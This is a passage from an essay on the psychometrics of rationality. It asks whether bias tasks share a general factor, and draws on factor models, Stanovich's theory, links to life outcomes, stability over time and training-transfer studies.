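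Shalizi ran a larger version on a computer. He simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities taking 11 tests, each of which depended on at least 232 of those abilities. Only three abilities affected all 11 tests. A single factor described 48% of the variance in the scores, and a standard test of fit did not reject the one-factor model. The factor described more of the variance in that run than in most, but the average over 1,000 repetitions was still 29%.

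So neither a positive manifold nor a well-fitting one-factor model establishes that people have a faculty of rationality. More factor analysis won't settle the matter. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they offer "radically different interpretations" of how the brain works.

Positive correlations can arise without a common cause, but a strong common cause would normally produce strong correlations. The correlations below .20 that Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov found among fairly reliable tests therefore limit how much any single cause can contribute to those scores. Correlations of .60 would not have settled whether there was a single cause.

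Thomson came to believe that something like his model was true of the mind, a much stronger claim than that it could be true. Tredoux objects that the model assumes what it was supposed to replace. Every element has to be capable of helping on any test, so each is a small piece of general ability, and the result is "a gaggle of little gs". Thomson also has to assume how many elements each test uses, and those numbers serve the same purpose as Spearman's loadings. Willerman and Bailey's *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests* (1987) considers the theory probably wrong because some mental abilities seem to be anatomically or functionally independent. If tests that share no elements still correlate, overlap can't be the reason. Shalizi objects that the model fits a single factor too well, while real intelligence tests need several.

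These objections count against Thomson's theory of intelligence more than against his counterexample. They also suggest how to improve the idea for rationality tests. Nobody thinks the Linda problem depends on a random selection of skills, so a useful theory would specify which skills each test requires.

### Mindware, noticing and override

Stanovich's theory, which guided the design of the CART, divides the mind into three parts. The *autonomous mind* supplies fast answers without effort. The *algorithmic mind* does slow, deliberate thinking, and tests of fluid intelligence measure its capacity to do so. The *reflective mind* consists of a person's goals and habits of thought, including how readily they question an answer that seems right. People taking intelligence tests are told to do their best on a clearly defined problem, so Stanovich thinks the tests measure little of the reflective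 mind.

In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, a chapter of the CART book, Stanovich names three requirements for answering correctly when intuition suggests a wrong answer. People must have the relevant mindware, detect that their intuition needs checking, and override it. *The Cognitive Science of Rationality* presents the process as a series of steps. In the Linda problem, for example, if Anna has never learned that a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, she has nothing to put in place of her intuition. If she knows the rule but doesn't notice that it applies, she will still judge by how well each option fits Linda's description. If she does notice, a moment's restraint may be enough, because the rule is easy to apply. Other problems require her to suppress the intuition through several steps of reasoning, and she will fail if she lacks the capacity to do so.

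Mindware can also make reasoning worse. *A Taxonomy of Bias* describes a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, in which 44% of members believed in astrology and 56% in extraterrestrial visitors. Without figures for the general public, we can't tell whether intelligence protected these people from such beliefs at all, but it clearly didn't protect them much. Stanovich's explanation is that beliefs, like genes, can spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are true or useful to the people who hold them.

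The requirements are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A wrong answer to the Linda problem looks the same whichever requirement Anna failed to meet. Noticing that a first answer might be wrong also depends on mindware, since someone who doesn't know the conjunction rule has little reason to doubt hers.

### Correlations that depend on the mix of demands

If Stanovich is right, two tests should correlate to the extent that they require the same skills. The table gives invented loadings for four tests on three unrelated skills.

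| Test | Knowing probability rules | Noticing | Sustained override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus problem | .7 | .1 | .3 |
| Linda problem | .4 | .6 | .1 |
| Syllogisms | 0 | .2 | .6 |
| Bat and ball | 0 | .6 | .2 |

To get the correlation between two tests, we multiply their loadings on each skill and add up the products. For the virus and Linda problems, that is .28 + .06 + .03 = .37. The bat and ball problem correlates at .38 with Linda but only .12 with the virus problem. The syllogisms correlate at .20 with the virus problem, .18 with Linda and .24 with the bat and ball. All six correlations are positive, but one factor can't reproduce them. If it could, the virus problem's correlations with the syllogisms and the bat and ball (.20 and .12) would be proportional to Linda's (.18 and .38), and they are far from proportional.

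The theory gives a reason why factors have varied so much from one battery to the next. A battery of problems like Linda and the bat and ball would produce a factor that mainly reflected whether people noticed that a tempting answer was wrong, while a battery of statistics problems would produce one that mainly reflected what they knew. Grimm and Richter's four subtests all have tempting wrong answers, so they may be a battery of the first kind.

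Adding up loadings is a simplification, because a person generally has to meet all of Stanovich's requirements to pass a test. Suppose half of all people notice when an intuition needs checking, and those who notice on one test always notice on the other. Each test also requires its own rule, which only 20% of people know, and knowing one rule is unrelated to knowing the other. Then 10% pass each test and 2% pass both, which gives a correlation of only .11. If 80% knew each rule, 40% would pass each test, 32% would pass both, and the correlation would be .67. So even a completely general trait can produce only a weak correlation between tests when most people lack the knowledge to benefit from it. Correlations between tests should therefore rise when researchers first teach everyone the rules.

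The chain implies that intelligence, which helps people sustain an override, can make a difference only to those who have the mindware and notice the need for an override. It makes no difference when intuition already gives the right answer, as in the card task about beer drinkers. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports the seven studies behind the finding, mentioned earlier, that ability is unrelated to many classic biases. In a further experiment, people with higher ability again did better on syllogisms and the card task, and were also less prone to *probability matching*. If a light is red 70% of the time and green 30%, people who match guess red 70% of the time and are right on 58% of trials. They would be right on 70% if they always guessed red.

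Stanovich and West's theory is meant to predict which biases will correlate with ability. It fits the contrast between framing problems, where people who see only one version have no hint that anything is wrong, and syllogisms, where people are told to ignore their beliefs. But the theory can explain almost any result if researchers decide what a test demands after seeing its correlations. They could say that a correlation is missing because nobody noticed the problem, nobody knew the rule, or everybody found the test easy. To check the theory fairly, researchers would need independent judges to rate each test's demands in advance, and then see whether tests with similar ratings correlate more strongly.

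### Numeracy and open-minded thinking

Researchers have also started by finding a factor and then looked for traits that account for it. Erceg, Galić and Bubić did this in two studies, reported in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (2022). In both, a single factor best described performance on several well-known bias tasks, but it explained only a modest part of the variance. They compared this factor with fluid intelligence, personality, superstition and belief in conspiracies, among other things. It correlated most strongly with numeracy, which is skill with numbers and probabilities, and actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. The tasks had "very little" in common, and these two traits largely accounted for it.

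The two correlates, numeracy and open-mindedness, fit Stanovich's theory well, since numeracy is a kind of mindware and open-minded people should be readier to question an intuition. They fit the idea of a single faculty less well, because they are different things. If all the tests in a battery depend on both in about the same proportions, the battery will appear to have one factor. The single factor in Erceg, Galić and Bubić's data may therefore reflect at least two influences.

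Numeracy may also matter partly because of the scoring. Some of the problems from the study, which *Base-rate neglect (statistical)* lists, have the same weakness as the one about Kurt on Wall Street. Only answers based on the numbers in the question earn credit, and numerate people are presumably more inclined to answer that way.

*A reflection on cognitive reflection* (Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić, 2020) compared the CRT with the Berlin Numeracy Test, which, unlike the CRT, has no tempting wrong answers. Largely the same traits accounted for performance on both. This is a problem for the idea that tests of reasoning and judgement all require people to notice a tempting wrong answer and override it.

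### Reasoning, confidence and caution

Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics*, proposed a different explanation of why some people catch their mistakes. People differ consistently in how confident they generally feel and in how confident they need to be before they act, but the researchers doubt that people differ much in their ability to tell when they are wrong. Someone who is rarely sure, and who won't answer until she is, will check her right answers as well as her wrong ones, which helps her on problems with a tempting wrong answer.

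Jackson and colleagues tested 250 first-year psychology students at the University of Sydney. The students solved matrix puzzles, verbal analogies and number series, and rated their confidence in each answer. To measure how confident the students needed to be before acting, the researchers had them play a doctor who diagnoses patients with a fictional virus and then either treats them or orders a blood test. A student who treats whenever she is 55% sure has a lower threshold than one who waits until she is 90% sure. A similar task involved investments.

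The students also took seven bias tasks. Jackson and colleagues dropped the tests of sunk costs and ambiguity aversion because their reliabilities were only .39 and .43. The remaining five were the CRT, three tasks from the A-DMC (applying decision rules, consistency in risk perception and resistance to framing) and a set of choices between sure and risky contracts. The researchers used reasoning ability, confidence and threshold to predict scores on each task, and checked whether the unexplained parts of the scores still correlated. None of these correlations differed significantly from zero, and setting all ten to zero did not significantly worsen the model's fit. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the three traits explain everything the tasks have in common.

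The four tasks with right answers shared little that needed explaining. Their six correlations averaged about .16, and nearly half of the total came from one correlation of .43, between the CRT and applying decision rules. With 250 people, a leftover correlation of .10 would also not have differed significantly from zero.

Reasoning ability alone seems enough to explain the one large correlation, between the CRT and applying decision rules. We can estimate from Jackson and colleagues' correlations that the CRT correlates at about .71 with the common factor of the three reasoning tests, and applying decision rules at about .67. If that factor were all that linked the two tasks, they would correlate at .48 (.71 × .67), slightly more than the .43 observed. Confidence and thresholds may help predict individual tasks, but they have little shared variance left to explain. Thresholds were the weakest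 predictor. Students with higher thresholds did better on the CRT and took fewer risky contracts, but did not do significantly better on the other tasks.

The result for confidence is also less novel than it looks. More confident students tended to do better on the CRT, at correlations of .23 to .30, because they were usually better reasoners. Low confidence went with good performance only after adjustment for reasoning ability. Among students who reason equally well, the more confident ones are more overconfident, so the finding amounts to a link between overconfidence, which the A-DMC treats as a bias in its own right, and other biases.

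The claim that people don't differ in how well they detect their errors relies on earlier research in which measures of this skill were unreliable. Such measures compare a person's confidence on right and wrong answers, and scores based on comparisons are often unreliable even when people do differ. So error detection, Stanovich's second requirement, may still be a stable skill.

### Reflection without a tempting answer

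If high scorers on the CRT do well on other tests because they resist tempting answers, their advantage should shrink when there is nothing to resist. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (Glöckner and Jekel, 2026) examined 249 people who had each made 250 choices between two shares. Four sources rated each share as good or bad, and participants could see how often each source was right. Suppose a source with 78% accuracy favours share A, sources with 70% and 65% accuracy favour B, and the fourth rates them the same. The first source gives odds of .78 ÷ .22, or 3.5 to 1, for A. If the sources are independent, the other two together give odds of (.70 ÷ .30) × (.65 ÷ .35), or 4.3 to 1, for B, so B is the better choice under Bayes' rule. Participants earned 4 cents for each choice that matched the Bayesian answer.

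On average, 85% of choices did. People with higher CRT scores made more such choices, with a correlation of .32, although the task contained no trap. They were also more consistent in a separate set of choices between gambles. When Glöckner and Jekel controlled for intelligence, age and sex, the CRT's weight in predicting share choices fell to .14 and was no longer significant.

Imperfect measurement of intelligence may explain even that remainder, as in the example about grades. The intelligence test had a reliability of .70 and correlated at .62 with the CRT and .39 with rational choices. Correcting those two correlations for the test's unreliability reduces the CRT's weight to slightly below zero, so intelligence could explain the whole advantage, at least in this task.

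People with high CRT scores didn't take longer over their choices or feel more confident. Of the several models of decision-making that Glöckner and Jekel fitted, the best for both high and low scorers was a network model in which pieces of information support or suppress one another until one option wins. It predicted 84% of the choices of people who had solved none of the seven CRT problems (only seven people) and 91% of the choices of those who had solved them all. Glöckner and Jekel infer that reflective people use the same process as everyone else, but more consistently.

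The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The model tends to predict much the same choices as Bayes' rule, so anyone who chooses well will also fit the model well. High scorers even fitted the rule "follow the most accurate source" better than low scorers did, presumably because different strategies often lead to the same choice. More tellingly, people who took longer made more rational choices, with a correlation of .40, although time was unrelated to CRT scores. Time, intelligence and CRT scores each contributed separately to predicting how rationally people chose. So at least two things helped people choose well, and the CRT didn't capture one of them, which was probably care or effort.

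The CRT still predicts bias better than people's descriptions of themselves do. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, argue that this is because it measures what people do. *The Role of Dispositional Intuitive versus Deliberative Thinking in Classic Heuristics* reports two studies, with 1,071 and 480 participants, in which cognitive reflection was the most consistent predictor of performance on tasks testing several biases. Self-reported thinking style and self-control predicted little or nothing.

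In the same two studies, the biases hardly correlated with one another. If reflection correlates at .25 with each of two biases, it contributes only .25 × .25, or about .06, to the correlation between them. So a trait can influence many kinds of judgement and still produce a general factor too weak to be of much use.

### Myside bias

Myside bias is the hardest case for every account so far. In two experiments with 1,484 university students, Stanovich and West (2007) studied what they call natural myside bias, the kind people show when nobody has asked them to be impartial. They compared groups with different stakes in a question. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. If intelligence protects people from this bias, the gap between the groups should be smaller among more intelligent students. Across eight such comparisons, they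 found very little evidence that it was.

In comparisons of this kind, the belief may explain the habit, since people who doubt that smoke is harmful may be more willing to take up smoking. Another experiment by the same researchers avoids this problem. They told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% wanted the United States to ban it. Other students read the same statistic about an American car on sale in Germany, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Again, the size of the bias was unrelated to intelligence.

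Stanovich's theory can explain why ability doesn't help. In the syllogism task, where ability does help, the instructions tell people to set their beliefs aside. Nothing in the car problem suggests to people that their nationality might be distorting their judgement, so they don't use their capacity for override. But if this explanation is right, people who habitually question their own views should notice the danger without a prompt and show less bias. Stanovich and West found that myside bias was relatively independent of thinking dispositions too. They speculate that the explanation lies in the beliefs themselves, some of which may spread partly because they make people resistant to contrary evidence. Myside bias would then depend on which beliefs a person has picked up, rather than on how well they think in general.

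The independence of myside bias from intelligence doesn't rule out a general factor of rationality, because a test can have no loading on g and still load on something that only rationality tests share. The bias's weak link with thinking dispositions is stronger evidence against a general factor. Open-mindedness is one of the two traits that best explained Erceg, Galić and Bubić's factor, and if it doesn't reduce myside bias, it is hard to see what would connect that bias to the other rationality tests.

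The design of these experiments prevents a direct answer. A student who read only one version of the car problem has no individual bias score, so nobody can correlate her bias with her performance on the Linda problem. Giving her both versions would alert her to the experiment's purpose. The 1998 argument evaluation test did produce individual scores, but students were told to disregard their opinions.

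The definition of the general factor requires only that nearly all rationality tests load on it, so a defender could accept one minor exception among twenty. Myside bias is too important to count as minor, because fitting one's beliefs to the evidence is what epistemic rationality means. The defender might do better to claim a factor for how well people reason when a problem alerts them to the need for care. Most existing batteries measure something close to that, but people usually get no such warning in ordinary life.

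## Testing a common factor against life outcomes, time and training

A factor that affects people's answers only when a test alerts them to be careful might make little difference to how they live. Factor analysis can't show whether it does, because it uses only the scores in the battery. If the scores predict life outcomes such as eviction, the tests measure something that matters outside the laboratory. If people keep their ranks for years, the tests measure something more lasting than a temporary state such as boredom. Only an intervention, such as training, can help to show whether the factor causes the scores or just summarises them.

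### What a factor implies about outcomes

Suppose a common factor F affects whether people fall behind with the rent, and the tests have no other connection with rent. The one-factor model then gives

correlation between test and outcome = the test's loading × correlation between F and the outcome

If F correlates at .40 with paying on time, tests A to D, which have loadings of .8, .5, .6 and .4, should correlate with paying on time at .32, .20, .24 and .16. If only test B predicts who pays on time, the useful skill is probably specific to B. The battery's total would predict the outcome in either case, so a successful prediction from it shows that the scores are useful, but not that they have a common cause.

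### The Decision Outcomes Inventory

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff created the Decision Outcomes Inventory for their 2007 study of the A-DMC. People report which of 41 bad outcomes they have experienced, mostly over the past ten years, from returning a rented film unwatched to spending a night in a jail cell. For 35 of the outcomes, they first say whether they could have experienced it, because only someone who planned to take a flight, for example, could have missed one. The 2007 score gave more weight to rarer outcomes. Geisler and Allwood point out in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* (2015) that this assumes rarer outcomes are more serious.

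A-DMC scores had a correlation of .29 with better outcomes, according to UBC Sauder. Parker and colleagues report that the relationship remained after they adjusted for age, socio-economic status and cognitive ability.

Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, reanalysed the data on the same 360 adults, examining each outcome separately. The table gives some of their results. For each outcome, it includes only people who could have experienced it.

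| Outcome | Lower half on the A-DMC | Upper half on the A-DMC |
|---|---|---|
| Had electricity, cable, gas or water cut off for late payment | 27.9% | 4.6% |
| Got kicked out of a rented home before the lease ended | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Locked their keys in the car | 56.1% | 52.5% |
| Got lost for more than 10 minutes while driving | 60.5% | 70.6% |
| Had more than $5,000 in credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% |

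On average, people in the lower half had experienced 32.3% of the outcomes they could have had, compared with 24.8% in the upper half. Eight of the 41 outcomes, including credit card debt, were more common in the upper half. The credit card result probably reflects access to credit, because people with high A-DMC scores tended to have higher socio-economic status. The screening question established only that people had owned a card, not that they could have borrowed $5,000.

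Money and opportunity may also explain part of the overall relationship. Someone one standard deviation higher on the A-DMC had 45% lower odds of having gone bankrupt, but only 8% lower odds after adjustment for age and status. The reduction in the odds of eviction barely changed, from 75% to 72%. In predicting the percentage of all the outcomes that a person had experienced, the A-DMC's weight fell from .26 to .15, well below the weight for age (.36). The researchers measured status only roughly, by the organisations through which they had recruited people, so some of the remaining .15 could reflect poverty. But bad decisions can also cause poverty, in which case adjusting for status removes part of the effect under study.

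The 2015 analysis did not adjust for cognitive ability. It used the same people as the 2007 analysis, so it was not an independent replication. For this questionnaire, the claim that decision competence matters beyond intelligence therefore depends on the 2007 analysis.

### Failures to repeat the result

Geisler and Allwood gave five of the six A-DMC tasks and a shortened version of the Inventory to 111 Swedish social workers. No task correlated significantly with the Inventory. If the 2007 results held in this group, we would expect a typical task to correlate with the Inventory at only about .17. In a sample of this size, a correlation that weak would miss significance more often than not, but it would still be unlikely for all five tasks to miss it.

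The shortened Inventory may have contributed. To suit a professional sample, Geisler and Allwood removed six outcomes, including infidelity, unplanned pregnancy and a night in jail, which were among those that differed most between the two halves of the American sample. But the five tasks correlated with one another at an average of only .03 among the social workers, and .09 among 90 police investigators in another of their studies, so there was hardly a common factor to make predictions with. Only 15% of the invited social workers completed the survey, and people in one profession are probably more alike than a cross-section of Pittsburgh residents. Both would tend to weaken the correlations.

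Erceg, Galić and Bubić tested a factor among bias tasks more directly. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reports that they found no evidence that performance on the tasks predicted scores on the Decision Outcomes Inventory, satisfaction with job and career, or peer ratings of the quality of people's decisions. The best predictors of Decision Outcomes Inventory scores were the personality traits conscientiousness and emotional stability. Berthet and colleagues found much the same in unpublished results.

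The conflict with the 2007 study may come from the choice of tests. Applying decision rules, the A-DMC task with the highest loading in 2007, mainly rewards careful reading. That kind of care could help people pay bills on time, whether or not they are prone to biases.

Noise is a less convincing explanation. The A-DMC total correlated with outcomes at .29 in the 2007 study, and its reliability as a measure of what its tasks share is about .61. We can therefore estimate that the common factor itself correlates with outcomes at .29 ÷ √.61, or about .37. If the same factor ran through seven bias tasks that correlated with each other at only .10, their total would have a reliability of .44 and should still correlate with outcomes at .37 × √.44, or about .25. A study of 200 people would nearly always detect a correlation of that size.

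### What people report about themselves

People may forget bad outcomes or prefer not to admit them. Parker and colleagues were surprised by how many bad outcomes their participants reported, and speculate that a long list of possible misfortunes made it easier to admit a few. They would still like the answers checked against other records.

Self-report may also exaggerate how well personality predicts outcomes. Someone who wants to make a good impression can claim both to be conscientious and never to have bounced a cheque, which creates a correlation between the two questionnaires. Wanting to make a good impression doesn't improve anyone's score on the Linda problem in the same way. But personality's advantage is probably partly real, since many of the outcomes, such as lost keys and forgotten birthdays, depend more on being organised than on choosing well.

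A bad outcome can follow a good decision. A divorce counts against people on the Inventory even if it was the best way out of a bad marriage. Geisler and Allwood compared Inventory scores with people's own reports of daily hassles and satisfaction with life. In a sample of 175 Swedes, those with better outcomes reported fewer hassles, with a correlation of .31, but were not significantly more satisfied. Among the social workers, better outcomes did go with greater satisfaction, at .29. Scores on the A-DMC tasks did not predict either hassles or satisfaction well.

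Parker and colleagues' 2018 study included some evidence that didn't depend on the participants' honesty. It used data from a project that had followed children from about age 11, many of whose fathers had abused drugs or alcohol. Teenagers whose mothers described more delinquent behaviour at 14 had lower decision scores at 19. Adjusting for ability weakened relationships of this kind. Several remained significant for the test at 19, but most did not for the test at 30. The behaviour came before the tests, so the scores can't have caused it, though an earlier form of the same trait may have influenced both.

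Beliefs are another kind of outcome. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students*, found that rational thinking, thinking styles and self-control predicted how far 159 students endorsed poorly supported beliefs, while intelligence did not. This looks like the best evidence so far that rationality is separate from intelligence. But the CART includes subtests for superstition and conspiracy beliefs, so the study may be better evidence about which rationality tests correlate than about the consequences of being rational.

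### Consistent choices and cooperation

In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) report an experiment at the University of Nottingham in which they observed people's behaviour instead of asking about it. They first measured how consistently 256 people made choices about money. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out one of them at random. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round.

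Suppose Anna can have up to 400 points in account A, up to 200 in account B, or any mixture along the line between them. If she puts everything into B, she has an even chance of 200 points or nothing. This is a mistake whatever her attitude to risk, because 200 points in A and 100 in B would have given her an even chance of 200 or 100. Her consistency score can be no higher than .50, because she could have got an equally good gamble by using half her budget on A alone. Choices in different rounds can also contradict one another. For example, she might pick one division when a second was available, and later pick the second when she could have had the first with points to spare. A score of 1 means that some sensible set of preferences explains all 25 choices. The average score was .83.

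Participants then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 48 units if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. After every round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so building trust could earn a player more. Without telling participants, the researchers paired them only with others in the same quarter of the consistency ranking.

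The most consistent quarter of players cooperated no more than the rest in the first round, but over the whole session they cooperated about 21 percentage points more often. By the later games they cooperated close to 80% of the time, against about 50% for the rest. To find out why, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues worked out which of four strategies best fitted each player's choices. One was tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. They then estimated two kinds of error. In an *action error*, a player defects when their strategy calls for cooperation. In a *transition error*, a player loses track of the game and acts as though their partner had done something else.

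In the second half of the session, the most consistent players had an action error rate of 2.4%, compared with 8.5% for the others. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that consistency promotes cooperation mainly by preventing action errors, while intelligence does so mainly by preventing transition errors. Their evidence on intelligence comes from an experiment by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in which people of similar intelligence played one another.

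The two mechanisms are less separate than this suggests. The less consistent players also made significantly more transition errors, 3.8% against 1.8%. The main comparisons don't adjust for intelligence, although the participants took a short version of Raven's Matrices. Everyone completed the budget task and the game in the same 90 minutes, so a participant who was tired or bored could have done badly on both.

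Grouping similar people together may have magnified the effect. One accidental defection can provoke retaliation, so a small difference in carefulness can lead to a large difference in cooperation when careful people play only with each other. Even so, the experiment shows that a rationality score can predict behaviour with money at stake. But consistency across budgets is a single test, so the results don't establish that a general factor was responsible. A separate skill at sticking to a plan would explain them just as well.

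### Eleven years between tests

A single bad day can't explain a correlation between tests taken years apart. In the 2018 study, 146 people took the youth version of the decision-making battery at 19 and the A-DMC at 30. Their overall scores correlated at .50, or .33 after controlling for two measures of cognitive ability. Scores on most of the individual tasks were much less stable.

| Task | Correlation between ages 19 and 30 |
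|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | .55 |
| Recognizing social norms | .29 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | .18 |
| Resistance to framing | .17 |
| Consistency in risk perception | .07 |
| Under/overconfidence | −.03 |

The youth tests were shorter and less reliable, which explains some of the low correlations. The two sunk-cost questions used at age 19 had an alpha of only .13. The overconfidence result shows again that the difference between two scores can be much less stable than the scores themselves. Accuracy at 19 correlated .45 with accuracy at 30, and confidence correlated .54 between the same ages, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was not stable at all.

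The totals correlated at .50, although each task correlated with its own later version at only about .20 on average. The correlation between the totals depends on all 36 pairings of a task at 19 with a task at 30, and only six of these pair a task with its own later version. For the totals to correlate at .50, the other 30 pairings, such as framing at 19 with social norms at 30, must average about .13. Different tasks taken on the same day correlated at an average of .13 among the 19-year-olds and .15 among the 30-year-olds. Performance on one task therefore predicted performance on a different task about as well 11 years later as in the same session, which is useful evidence about the common factor.

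This calculation is rough, and with 146 people the average correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .08 to .17. But it should have been close to zero if the tasks had correlated only because some people were bored during the session. Whatever the A-DMC tasks share seems to be weak and very durable. The task of applying decision rules is not solely responsible, because the totals still correlated at .35 without it.

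A durable factor could still be intelligence, which is very stable. The drop from .50 to .33 shows that ability accounts for some of the stability, and better measures of ability might account for more. Lasting circumstances could also contribute, since participants from poorer families and neighbourhoods had lower scores, and people who grow up with few advantages often still have few at 30.

In 2025, Grimm and Richter also studied the stability of rational thinking among university students. *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students* cites their study as evidence that students' rational thinking improves little at university. That evidence concerns the average and doesn't show whether individual students keep their ranks, because they can change places while the average stays the same.

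Scores can also change quickly without training. In *The stability of syllogistic reasoning performance over time* (2022), 100 people solved syllogisms twice, a week apart. They improved on valid syllogisms but not on invalid ones, where the right answer is that no conclusion follows, and some people changed much more than others. A training study therefore needs a control group that takes the same tests twice.

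### What training should do to the other tests

If a course raises the common factor by half a standard deviation and changes nothing else, scores on each test should rise by 0.5 times that test's loading. Scores on Test A, which has a loading of .8, would rise by 0.40 standard deviations, those on B by 0.25, C by 0.30 and D by 0.20. If the tests merely overlap, or the factor is only a summary, there is no reason to expect gains in these proportions.

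Grimm and Richter tested this on the 149 students whose scores on rational thinking and argument evaluation correlated at .30. They gave the students a short computer-based course in either rational thinking or a reading strategy. The rational thinking course explained fast and slow thinking and common biases, offered practical tips, and included eight practice problems with detailed feedback. The pretest and posttest were a week apart. If a common cause produced the correlation and the rational thinking course strengthened that cause, both scores should have improved.

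The trained students scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher than the control group on rational thinking, after adjustment for their earlier scores, but the difference on argument evaluation was 0.00. Preliminary results from a second experiment, with 108 students, showed the same pattern.

Both groups in the first experiment improved at evaluating arguments. Perhaps the reading course also taught something useful about arguments, which would have hidden a benefit of the rationality course. The second experiment makes this less likely, because its control group did only sentence comprehension tasks. Practice from taking the test twice is a simpler explanation.

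### Why failed transfer is weak evidence

The first experiment was too small to rule out the transfer that a common cause might produce. If the course had worked only through that cause, the expected gain on argument evaluation would be 0.46 times that test's loading divided by the rational thinking test's loading. We don't know the two loadings, but the tests' correlation of .30 means that they multiply to .30. If both were about .55, the expected gain would be 0.46. It would be 0.22 if the rational thinking test had a loading of .8 and argument evaluation .375, and only 0.14 if the rational thinking test measured the common cause perfectly. The estimated gain was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.27, which is strong evidence against a gain of 0.46 but is compatible with 0.22 or 0.14.

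A common factor could still exist even if a much larger experiment excluded those as well. Students who practise problems like the ones in a test may improve only the part of their score that is specific to that test. A common cause could therefore produce the correlation of .30 even though the course left that cause unchanged.

Failed transfer would be stronger evidence against a proposed common cause if researchers could show independently that training had changed that cause. Suppose the general factor is a habit of checking one's first answer. Researchers could teach the habit, confirm with a separate measure that students had learned it, and then look for gains on other tests. If there were none, that habit could not be what the tests share, though some other common cause would still be possible.

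Even when training appears to transfer, it can be unclear what improved. Parker and colleagues (2015) mention that targeted teaching has improved decision-making competence among high-school students. A higher total could mean that all six tasks improved in proportion to their loadings on the common factor, or that students got much better at one or two. A more informative design teaches half the students about syllogisms and base rates, and the other half about the card task and the conjunction rule, then tests everyone on all four. If each half improves only on the tasks it was taught, the course taught separate pieces of mindware. If both halves improve on everything, they learned something broader, though that could be as simple as learning to expect trick questions.

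Learned rules can also last, so stability over time doesn't prove that a trait is hard to change. Daily Nous' *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students* (2026) describes a comparison of 113 students who took a critical thinking course with 284 who didn't. At the end of the course, the trained students were about 1.4 standard deviations better at criticising flawed reasoning, and 16 months later they were still almost 1 standard deviation better.

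The researchers also included some sound reasoning, to check whether the course had simply made students suspicious. The trained students were somewhat more critical of that too, although the difference was not statistically significant. Studies of transfer need this kind of check because a student who has learned to distrust every obvious answer will do better on the Linda problem, the bat-and-ball problem and most other tests with a tempting wrong answer. The student's scores will rise together, much as if a common cause had increased, even if the student is no better at telling good reasoning from bad.
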